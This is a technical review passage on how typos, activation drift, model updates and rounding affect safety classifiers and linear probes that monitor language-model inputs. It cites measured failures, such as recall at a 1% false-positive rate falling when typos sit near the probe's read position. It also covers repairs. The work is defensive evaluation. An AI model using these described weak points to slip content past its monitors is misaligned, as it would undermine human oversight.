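A tester who checks only the items whose verdict changed, and drops those whose meaning also changed, can miss errors. Suppose noise makes 100 unsafe messages harmless, and a classifier correctly changes its verdict on 60 but still calls the other 40 unsafe. The tester drops the 60 and never examines the 40, which count as successes in the consistency test. Dropping every item with a changed verdict would be worse, because the flip rate would be zero for any classifier.

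A language model used as a filter can cause a milder form of the same bias, because it may misjudge the same wordings as the classifier. Suppose the meaning survives in 1,000 pairs and the classifier changes its verdict on 100 of them. If the filter wrongly rejects half of these 100 but only 5% of the other 900, 905 pairs remain, 50 of them with changed verdicts. The measured flip rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, although the filter removed fewer than a tenth of the pairs. The paraphrase filter that Pinneri and Louizos used could have the same effect.

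*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to recheck pairs of altered responses, then attributes any remaining change of preference to the judge's bias. This attribution would be right only if Gemini's filtering made no mistakes. *Say It Another Way* (2025) is more cautious about how it sorts paraphrases, noting that the results depend closely on the precision of its filtering rules.

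For *RefusalBench* (2025), an expert examined 180 altered items for each of two benchmarks. All of these items had already passed an automatic check unanimously. An audit like this can find bad items that the check let through, but not good ones that it rejected, and those may well be the hardest for a classifier.

The tester should decide which items are valid before running the classifier, and report how many were removed at each noise level. This check will usually remove more items as noise rises, so the items left at the highest levels may be unusually easy and make the classifier seem less affected by noise than it is. Removing an item from every level if it is rejected at any level keeps the levels comparable, but the whole test may then be too easy.

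### When people cannot tell either

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews studies in which readers understood misspelt text with little effort, even when the inner letters of words were scrambled. But *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* warns that rare technical terms can become unreadable when 20% of the longer content words contain typos.

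If half the readers take a garbled message for a threat and the other half can't make sense of it, the message may have no correct label. The sender may have meant a threat, but the message won't frighten people who can't read it. A platform could therefore reasonably leave it up, and a classifier that misses it has not clearly made a mistake.

Human performance is the natural comparison at high noise levels. In the earlier invented typo table, a guard model's unsafe recall was 70% when 20% of the words had typos and 41% when 40% did. If readers who saw only the noisy text recognised 98% of the unsafe messages at 20% noise and 50% at 40%, the model would be 28 points behind them at 20% but 9 points behind at 40%. Most of the model's larger drop in recall at 40% would then be due to information lost from the text.

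### Units of noise

The same typos can look mild or severe depending on the unit. Suppose a tester puts one wrong letter in each of three content words, and that half of the words in a message are content words:

| Unit | Message of 20 words, 100 characters | Message of 200 words, 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 3 | 3 |
| Share of characters | 3% | 0.3% |
| Share of all words | 15% | 1.5% |
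| Share of content words | 30% | 3% |

*PL-Guard* measured noise by the number of edits, up to 20 per text regardless of length, so its noise was heavier for short texts. Measuring noise as the share of words with typos corrects for length, but doesn't account for which words have the typos. Bassani and Sanchez put a typo in every keyword, which probably does more damage than the same number of typos in words like "with" and "from".

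Different kinds of noise can also do different amounts of damage at the same level. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured noise by word error rate, the number of words wrongly replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in the original. At similar rates, scanning errors lowered language models' scores more than speech-recognition errors did. They suggest this is because speech-recognition errors usually produce real words, while scanning errors produce words that break into unfamiliar fragments.

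When the added noise is filler, the total length of the text doesn't show how much of it is harmful. In a text of 4,096 words, a 20-word harmful request makes up 0.5% and a 200-word one makes up 4.9%. If dilution causes the classifier's misses, the harmful share is a better measure of the noise level than total length.

Some researchers measure pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. The noise limit of 0.01 in *UnsafeBench* equals about 2.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested how noticeable such changes are by asking people to pick out images altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps.

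Noise per pixel is also very different from the total amount of noise. If a tester adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each of d numbers, the total length of the change, in the ordinary geometric sense, is about

length ≈ σ × √d

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise of 0.01 per number has a total length of about 3.9.

The same formula applies to the activations inside a language model, where researchers measure noise as a distance or an angle. These units are useful for studying probes, but they are hard to interpret without a reference. David and colleagues provide one by reporting that activations for two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average in Llama 3.1 8B. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless image transformations as the reference, and divides the squared length of a change by the number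 of dimensions so that layers of different sizes are comparable.

### How many typos people make

The earlier figure that over 40% of real inputs contain errors comes from Wang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 examine 500 messages that people sent to a chatbot. The 40% covers messages with typos, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content, so the share with typos must be lower. The figure is also a share of messages, not words. If 40% of 20-word messages contained at least one typo, and typos occurred independently, only about 2.5% of words would have one.

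Other measurements cover different kinds of writing. *PromptSet* (2024) estimates that about one in eight prompts written by software developers contains a typo. The estimate is based on a spelling checker's results, corrected after two of the researchers reviewed a sample of its alarms and found that only 33% to 40% were real errors. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) reports that when 37,370 volunteers copied text on their phones, uncorrected errors made up 2.3% of what they typed. Typing studies normally calculate such rates per character. If this one did, and if errors were independent, about 11% of five-letter words would contain an error. Real errors cluster, which lowers the share of affected words, and people may type differently when they write their own messages.

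None of these studies measured the share of misspelt words in messages to chatbots, the number needed for a typical noise curve. Testers mostly choose a level instead. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collects real typos from corrections to Wikipedia but inserts them at an artificial default rate of 20% of words. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also instructs a simulated careless typist to make errors in about one word in five. David and colleagues explicitly make no claim that their bundle of typing errors matches any measured group of users.

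An operator can measure the typo rate in its own traffic and weight the curve by the share of messages at each rate. Suppose 70% of messages are clean, 20% have typos in about 5% of their words, 7% have them in 10%, 2% in 20% and 1% in 40%. The overall unsafe recall of the guard model in the invented table would then be 88.7%, only 1.3 points below its recall on clean text. The operator should measure unsafe messages separately if it can, because people who are angry or in distress may type less carefully.

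### A collapse at one degree

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) examines what happens to a safety probe, a classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, when a company updates the model. The researchers concluded that a change of about 1° is enough to make the probe useless, a result for which the choice of unit matters a great deal.

They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They ran each comment through two language models, Qwen-0.6B and Qwen-4B-Instruct, the second of which had been trained to follow instructions. From each model they recorded the activations at the comment's last word fragment, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers called an embedding, and scaled it to length 1. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's embeddings.

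To simulate updates, they left the classifier alone and altered the test embeddings, with a noise level σ that rose in steps from 0 to as much as 0.15. There were three kinds of drift:

- Gaussian drift adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every number.
- Directional drift adds the same vector of length σ to every embedding.
- Rotational drift turns every embedding using one random rotation, by an angle that increases with σ.

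The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90 on clean embeddings and fell by less than 5% when the noise was below σ = 0.01. Sahoo and colleagues say it falls to 0.50, no better than chance, at σ = 0.02, and they report an AUC of 0.4975 at σ = 0.028. The AUC collapsed under all three kinds of drift.

The classifier's confidence also remained high. It fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 on average, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues explain that random noise can push a score across the threshold without making it any less extreme. An operator who monitored only average confidence might therefore miss the failure.

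Some of the published figures conflict. Accuracy of 51.7% means that 48.3% of verdicts were wrong. If 38.4% of all verdicts were both wrong and highly confident, as the paper reports, then about 80% of the errors were highly confident, not 72%. The calibration error rises from 1.2% to 22.6% in the text but from 6.1% to 26.9% in a figure. Sahoo and colleagues also say instruction training makes toxic and safe comments harder to separate, but the two models they compare differ in size as well.

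### Checking the angle

The figure of 1° does not fit the paper's own formula for Gaussian drift, which gives about 31°. Sahoo and colleagues do not report this larger angle, which is calculated here from their published formulas. With σ = 0.02 and 896 dimensions, the noise has a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.60. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the original embedding, which has a length of 1, so the embedding turns by about arctan(0.60).

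| σ | Gaussian drift: length of noise | Gaussian drift: angle | Directional drift: angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° | 0.6° |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° | 1.1° |
| 0.028 | 0.84 | 40° | 1.6° |
| 0.15 | 4.49 | 77° | 8.5° |

At the highest noise level, the noise is more than four times as long as the embedding. The paper's appendix uses the same factor of 896 to calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 / (896 × 0.02²), or 2.79. The denominator is about 0.36, which is the square of 0.60.

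On this reading, the Gaussian result is much less surprising. The classifier still works after a random turn of about 17° and fails at around 31° to 40°, roughly the distance David and colleagues found between unrelated prompts in another model. The appendix's assumptions would still predict a milder failure at σ = 0.02 than the one observed, because with a typical score of 1 and noise of 0.60, only about 5% of typical verdicts would change. But if the embeddings share a large component, the differences between comments are much shorter than 1, and noise of 0.60 could easily exceed them.

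Directional drift really is about 1° at σ = 0.02, but it should hardly affect AUC. A linear classifier with weights w and offset b gives an embedding z the score w·z + b. Adding σv to every embedding changes the score to

w·(z + σv) + b = (w·z + b) + σ(w·v)

The last term is the same for every comment, so it doesn't change the ranking. Rescaling the embeddings to a length of 1 disturbs this slightly, typically by less than a tenth of a percent at this level. A constant shift could push most comments to one side of a fixed threshold, which would severely reduce accuracy without changing AUC.

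The reported collapse under directional drift therefore needs another explanation. The collapse under rotational drift is also puzzling, because that drift is only about 1.8° at σ = 0.02. The experiment may have processed drifted embeddings differently from clean ones, which could break the classifier regardless of the drift. Until someone reruns the code to check, the study is poor evidence that a 1° change disables a safety classifier.

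Sahoo and colleagues warn that the drift in their study may not resemble what real updates do, and that the size of drift in production is unknown. Yet they conclude that classifiers can fail catastrophically under realistic model updates and call for retraining after every update, even though they did not test a classifier on an updated model.

### Real model updates

Other researchers have since tested frozen probes on real updates and found much smaller losses of AUC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the turn did not predict the change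 well. Real updates can also be as small as about 1°. Tsatsos excluded some models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning because their activations were within about 1.1° of the originals.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more damage. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the median AUC by less than 0.01. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.037 to 0.057, and in 13.75% of those tests the AUC ended below 0.70. Probes for private information were affected most. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, which suggests the information was still in the activations but had moved.

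Fine-tuning the classifier itself can do far more damage. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after fine-tuning on harmless data, and that all of its outputs became ambiguous.

For frozen probes, the threshold may be a bigger problem than the ranking. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and ran 18 tests covering 16 public updates. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate fell sharply in one test, an update of Mistral 7B Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, and unsafe recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5% in the same test.

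This is close to what the formula for directional drift predicts, which is that scores shift together but keep their ranking. Such a shift can be simple to correct. In all nine tests of the first group, Shire and Kim restored the false positive rate to its target by choosing a new threshold using stored harmless prompts and no new labels.

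## Whether a small average drop means the classifier is still reliable

Researchers often call a classifier robust when adding noise lowers its average score by only a point or two. Krasnodębska and colleagues did so when typos and scanning errors lowered HerBERT's macro-F1 from 0.927 to 0.913. Na similarly called LeanGuard robust to errors in its training labels because it lost only 0.81 points of F1 for each 10% of labels corrupted. But Na also argues in the same paper that recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) matters more in production than F1.

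HerBERT was steadier than the other models in its test, but a small drop in an average score can still mean too many false alarms for an operator with a strict limit. The test set had 700 unsafe texts and 200 safe ones. If HerBERT had made 23 errors of each kind on clean text, for example, its macro-F1 would have been 0.926, and eight extra false alarms would have lowered it to 0.912. They would also have raised the false positive rate by 4 percentage points, four times the total that an operator with a 1% limit can accept.

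### A probe that reads one position

The best direct evidence comes from *Latent Undertow*, in which David and colleagues tested a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe classifies a user's message as benign or malicious using only the activation at the message's last token (a token is a word, a word fragment or a marker). Malicious messages include harmful requests, scams and text meant to override a chatbot's instructions.

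The data were 168,440 texts, 32% of them malicious, from 29 public datasets. David and colleagues trained the probe on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every text was tested once. Each test included roughly 22,800 safe texts, so a 1% FPR meant about 228 false alarms, far more than in most of the guard model tests described earlier.

They trained the probe on clean text and then added up to five ordinary typing errors to each test message, 3.3 on average:

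- a full stop in place of the final question mark
- a neighbouring-key typo in the last word
- another neighbouring-key typo a few words earlier
- a stray capital just before a punctuation mark
- a final full stop added or removed

Most of these errors fall near the end of the message, close to where the probe reads, so they make the test harder for this probe than the same number of randomly placed errors would.

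| | Clean | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe recall at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Unsafe recall at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% |

Adding the errors barely changes AUC, but at a 1% false positive rate, the share of unsafe messages that the probe misses rises from 2.6% to 14.6%. This 12-point loss of recall varied by only about half a point across the five tests, so it isn't due to chance. The errors probably caused little of the loss by changing what the messages meant. A language model compared Llama's answers to 49 malicious prompts with and without the errors, and flagged only one case in which Llama had interpreted the request differently.

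### How AUC and recall can disagree

A simplified picture of the scores shows how both results can be true. Suppose the messages fall into four bands:

| Score | Safe messages | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0% | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| High | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 0% | 2.6% | 14.6% |
| Low | 95% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, typos move 12% of the unsafe messages from the top band to the medium one. These messages now score below the most suspicious 5% of safe messages, so each loses only 5% of its comparisons with safe messages. AUC therefore falls by 0.12 × 0.05, or 0.006, from 0.9987 to 0.9927, which is close to the measured values.

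A threshold that flags 1% of safe messages lies inside the "high" band. Every unsafe message in the "medium" band scores below it, so recall falls by the full 12 points. To catch them, the operator would have to lower the threshold past the whole "high" band and flag 5% of safe messages.

This is also why moving the threshold doesn't fix the real probe. David and colleagues had already reset the threshold on the noisy text to keep the FPR at 1%, and recall was still only 85.4%. Even at 5% FPR, the probe catches only 96.7% of unsafe messages with typos, so getting back to 97.4% recall would mean more than five times as many false alarms as before.

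On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the typos lowered the scores of malicious messages by 0.053 on average and raised those of benign messages by 0.021. The typical message's score hardly changed, but one malicious message in twenty had its score fall by at least 0.49. If all scores had fallen by the same amount, a new threshold would have fixed the problem, as it did for the updated models that Shire and Kim tested.

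The size of a drop in AUC does set a limit on the damage. AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. If noise doesn't raise recall at any of them, then

average loss of recall below an FPR of α ≤ drop in AUC / α

With an AUC drop of 0.0055 and α at 1%, the limit is 55 percentage points. A tester who knew only the AUC drop could therefore not tell whether the probe had lost almost none of its recall at strict thresholds or more than half of it.

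For an operator who can accept a 5% FPR, perhaps because a second model checks every flag, the same typos would reduce recall by only 2.8 points. The small drop in AUC roughly reflects how little the typos matter in that case.

### What a typo does to the activations

To find out why a few typos are so damaging, David and colleagues put neighbouring-key typos into 100 harmless prompts and compared the activations with those for the clean text. At the typo, the activation's direction changed by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, but its length hardly changed. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. This test used actual typos in real prompts, unlike the simulated noise in the study by Sahoo and colleagues.

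The effect fades quickly. About ten tokens after the typo, the turn was less than 15% of its original size. A typo early in a long message therefore makes little difference to a probe that reads the end, while a change to the final punctuation mark can make a large one:

| Change | Tokens before the reading point | Turn at the reading point |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° |
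| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° |

David and colleagues left the slash out of their set of typing errors because it is an unusual mistake. Several errors together can still have a large effect. Changing "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?", along with other small errors, turned the activation at the end by 44.2°, more than the average difference between two unrelated prompts. Llama replied that the user probably meant France and gave the right answer.

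When the activation moves from x to x′, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·(x′ − x). If the activation keeps its length R and turns by an angle θ, then

|change in score| ≤ |w| × 2R × sin(θ/2)

The maximum change in score is about ten times as large for a turn of 50° as for a turn of 4.7°. The actual change can be smaller, because a turn in a direction that the weights aren't sensitive to doesn't change the score. That fits the measured scores, most of which barely moved while a few moved a great deal.

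The loss of recall depended on where the probe read, and a more complex classifier at the same position did no better. When David and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, recall fell by 12.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe.

### Clustered and spread-out typos

David and colleagues also tested probes that read more of the message, using designs from the work of Kramár and colleagues on Gemini. Besides the clustered errors near the end, they tried a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. They call this a stress test rather than a model of normal typing. The table gives the change in unsafe recall at 1% FPR, in percentage points:

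| Probe | Clustered errors | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention (a learned weight for each token) | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax (the highest scores in the message) | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The neural network that averages over all tokens loses the least performance when errors are clustered and by far the most when they are spread out. When only a few tokens near the end are affected, the rest of the message outweighs them. When half of the words contain typos, a plain average cannot give the damaged tokens less weight, whereas the attention and MultiMax probes can rely on the tokens that still give a clear signal. A developer who tested only clustered errors might well choose the averaging network.

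The differences among the best designs under spread-out typos are too small to matter. The attention probe lost an average of 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across the five tests, so its loss can't be distinguished from that of MultiMax or the average of the last 16 tokens.

### Two repairs

Replacing the single-position probe with one that reads the whole message would solve most of the problem with clustered errors, but would require rebuilding the monitoring system. David and colleagues tried two fixes that keep the linear probe.

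One method relies on how quickly the effect of a typo fades. The system adds a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that text instead. The system then discards the added text before the chatbot answers. The probe has to be retrained to read at the new position. The extra tokens add less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for 32 requests processed together.

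The other repair trains the probe on messages with typing errors. Each training message receives a random combination of errors, so that the probe doesn't just learn the combination used in the test.

| Probe | Recall at 1% FPR, clean | With clustered errors | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on noisy text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Reading after the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

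Training on noisy text recovers about 70% of the loss without hurting performance on clean messages. Reading later recovers 95%, improves recall on clean text, and doesn't require the developer to guess which errors users will make.

The published results for both repairs come from tests on clustered errors. The added text works particularly well on these because it moves the reading point away from them. It may help less when typos occur throughout a message, since their effects add up. In a separate measurement, two typos changed the activation after the second typo by 1.8 to 2.0 times as much as one typo alone.

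### Datasets left out of training

In all of these results, the test messages came from the same 29 datasets as the training messages. David and colleagues therefore ran a second series of tests, each time training the probes on 28 of the datasets and testing them on the remaining one.

Even without typos, AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. This loss of 0.08 to 0.18 is about 15 to 33 times the loss from typing errors in the original test. The comparison is a little unfair because the lower AUCs are averages over only the seven datasets that contain both safe and unsafe texts. Telling safe from unsafe messages within one dataset may be harder than telling an office email in one dataset from an attack in another.

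In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) made a fairer comparison by pooling the results for all datasets in both tests. With 18 datasets and no added noise, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when it was trained on texts from every dataset and 0.912 when it was not. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Probes may partly learn to recognise which dataset a text comes from. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious texts and five only benign ones, so a probe that recognised the style of a collection of office emails could label all of them correctly without detecting anything about safety. A separate classifier could identify a text's dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy. But removing 14 features that seemed to act as such shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

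The effect on thresholds can be even larger than the effect on ranking. APIGen-MT, one of the datasets that David and colleagues left out, consists of harmless conversations in which a chatbot uses software tools. At a threshold of 0.5, each of the five probe designs flagged at least 97% of these conversations, a much larger effect than typing errors had at any level in their study.

Adding typing errors to the left-out datasets gives a misleadingly mild result. The linear probe's average recall at 1% FPR fell by just 3.5 points, compared with 12 in the original test, but it had only 38.9% to begin with:

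| Dataset left out | Recall at 1% FPR, clean | With clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Jailbreak Classification | 82.4% | 71.2% |
| Jayavibhav | 44.8% | 43.6% |
| Deepset | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Qualifire | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| BIPIA | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Average | 38.9% | 35.4% |

The errors lower the probe's score by 8 and 11 points on the two datasets where it works well. The average drop is smaller because it includes two datasets where the probe detects almost nothing even without the errors, so its score can barely fall. The AgentDojo figures are also unreliable, because 99% of its 5,000 texts are malicious and the remaining 50 or so safe ones are too few to measure an FPR of 1%.

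The more successful repair also looks weaker on unfamiliar kinds of messages. Reading after the added text raised average recall on clean messages from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered recall by 4.5 points, slightly more than the 3.5 points without the repair. The 0.6-point loss in the original test therefore does not reliably predict the loss on unfamiliar messages.

These results suggest that a developer with time for only one further test would probably learn more from messages from a new source than from adding typos to familiar ones. Noise still matters once a classifier works well on its intended traffic, because typos can lower recall most when it starts high. The most informative test would add noise to a dataset that the developer kept out of training, and report both the recall on the clean messages and how much the noise lowers it.

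### Thresholds set on clean text

David and colleagues reset the threshold for each condition, but operators usually keep the threshold they already have. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, likewise sets each threshold to flag 1% of clean harmless prompts and keeps it fixed in every later test. In *Latent Undertow*, typos raised some benign scores (one in twenty by at least 0.185), so a threshold set for a 1% FPR on clean text would probably produce a higher FPR on text with typos.

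Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how much a threshold's false positive rate (FPR) can change when the harmless messages change. The detectors they tested mostly read a language model's internals to find prompts meant to get around its safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 carefully written instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users.

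For a linear probe on four language models, the false-positive rate (FPR) on one collection of real prompts was 12% to 20%. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Choosing a new threshold on real prompts brought the FPR back to roughly 5% or less, but it lowered the probe's average recall from 77–95% to 40–71%. The recall measured with the old threshold had depended on a higher FPR than the operator had accepted.

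This result doesn't show how much of the drift is due to noise, because real prompts differ from written instructions in topic and length as well as in typing. One case resembles the simplified picture of the scores given earlier. A detector had an AUC of 0.942 on one group of malicious prompts but caught only 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4%. At an FPR of 7.6% it caught all of them, because their scores lay close together just below the first threshold.

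### A broken promise of accuracy

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* shows that typos alone can cause the same problem, though it covers ordinary commands to a voice assistant rather than safety. The models, Jev and Laya, choose one of five descriptions of what the user wants and output a confidence level. Software then acts on the confident answers and sends the rest to a person.

The operator promises that at least 95% of the answers it acts on will be right. The audit used 1,000 clean commands to set a confidence threshold that would meet this target, with a margin for sampling error, and repeated this with many random samples. It then applied the thresholds to other commands, with and without noise.

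Typos, alone or mixed with other typing noise, lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Its thresholds were meant to keep accepted answers at least 95% accurate in at least 95% of samples. They met this target on clean commands, but in 9 of 12 noisy conditions, accepted answers were less than 95% accurate in 13% to 81% of samples. A version of Laya fine-tuned on clean commands lost 2.4 to 5.7 points and missed the target in 11 of 12 conditions, nearly always with at least 95% of samples falling short.

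The audit explains this in terms of slack, which is how far the accuracy of accepted answers on clean text exceeds the promised accuracy. If 96% of accepted answers are right and the promise is 95%, the slack is one percentage point, and any larger drop in accuracy breaks the promise.

Under the same noise, Jev's thresholds failed more often in English than in Portuguese, even though Jev was more accurate in English. It was right on 96.1% of clean English commands, so a threshold could accept nearly all of its answers and still meet the target, but with little room for error. When mixed noise affected 10% of words, accuracy fell to 94.8% and 75% of the thresholds failed. In Portuguese, its clean accuracy was 95.0%, so the audit's method probably had to set stricter thresholds, which left more room for error. The same noise lowered accuracy to 93.9%, but only 15% of the thresholds failed.

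A guarantee of this kind can fail by a very small margin. If software accepted every English answer under that noise, it would miss the target by 0.2 points, and few users would notice. The audit is therefore good evidence that a guarantee based on clean text doesn't extend to noisy text, but not that Jev becomes unreliable. It recommends choosing the threshold on messages that resemble real traffic, including typing errors.

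Training on noisy text helped here too. It raised the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy on noisy Portuguese commands from 93.0% to 94.6%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to noise, without lowering its 96.4% accuracy on clean commands.

### Rounding errors

Some small drops mean that a classifier is stable. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, studied the tiny rounding differences that arise when a company processes more requests at once or stores numbers with fewer digits. These differences slightly change the activations even though the text stays the same. Khatri trained 768 probes to detect spam or classify the sentiment of film reviews, then compared their classifications under different settings.

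Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points for probes that read the user's prompt, and only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. Probes that read the model's own output changed up to 2.8% of their verdicts, mainly because rounding caused the model to write different words. Where the words differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they matched.

Two to nine times as many verdicts changed as the change in average accuracy suggested, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. But the changes were about equally common in both classes, and AUC moved by at most 0.0005, a tenth of the drop in *Latent Undertow*. By the limit given earlier, an AUC drop of 0.0005 could still include an average loss of 5 percentage points of recall below 1% FPR, so an operator with a strict limit on false alarms would want to measure that recall directly.
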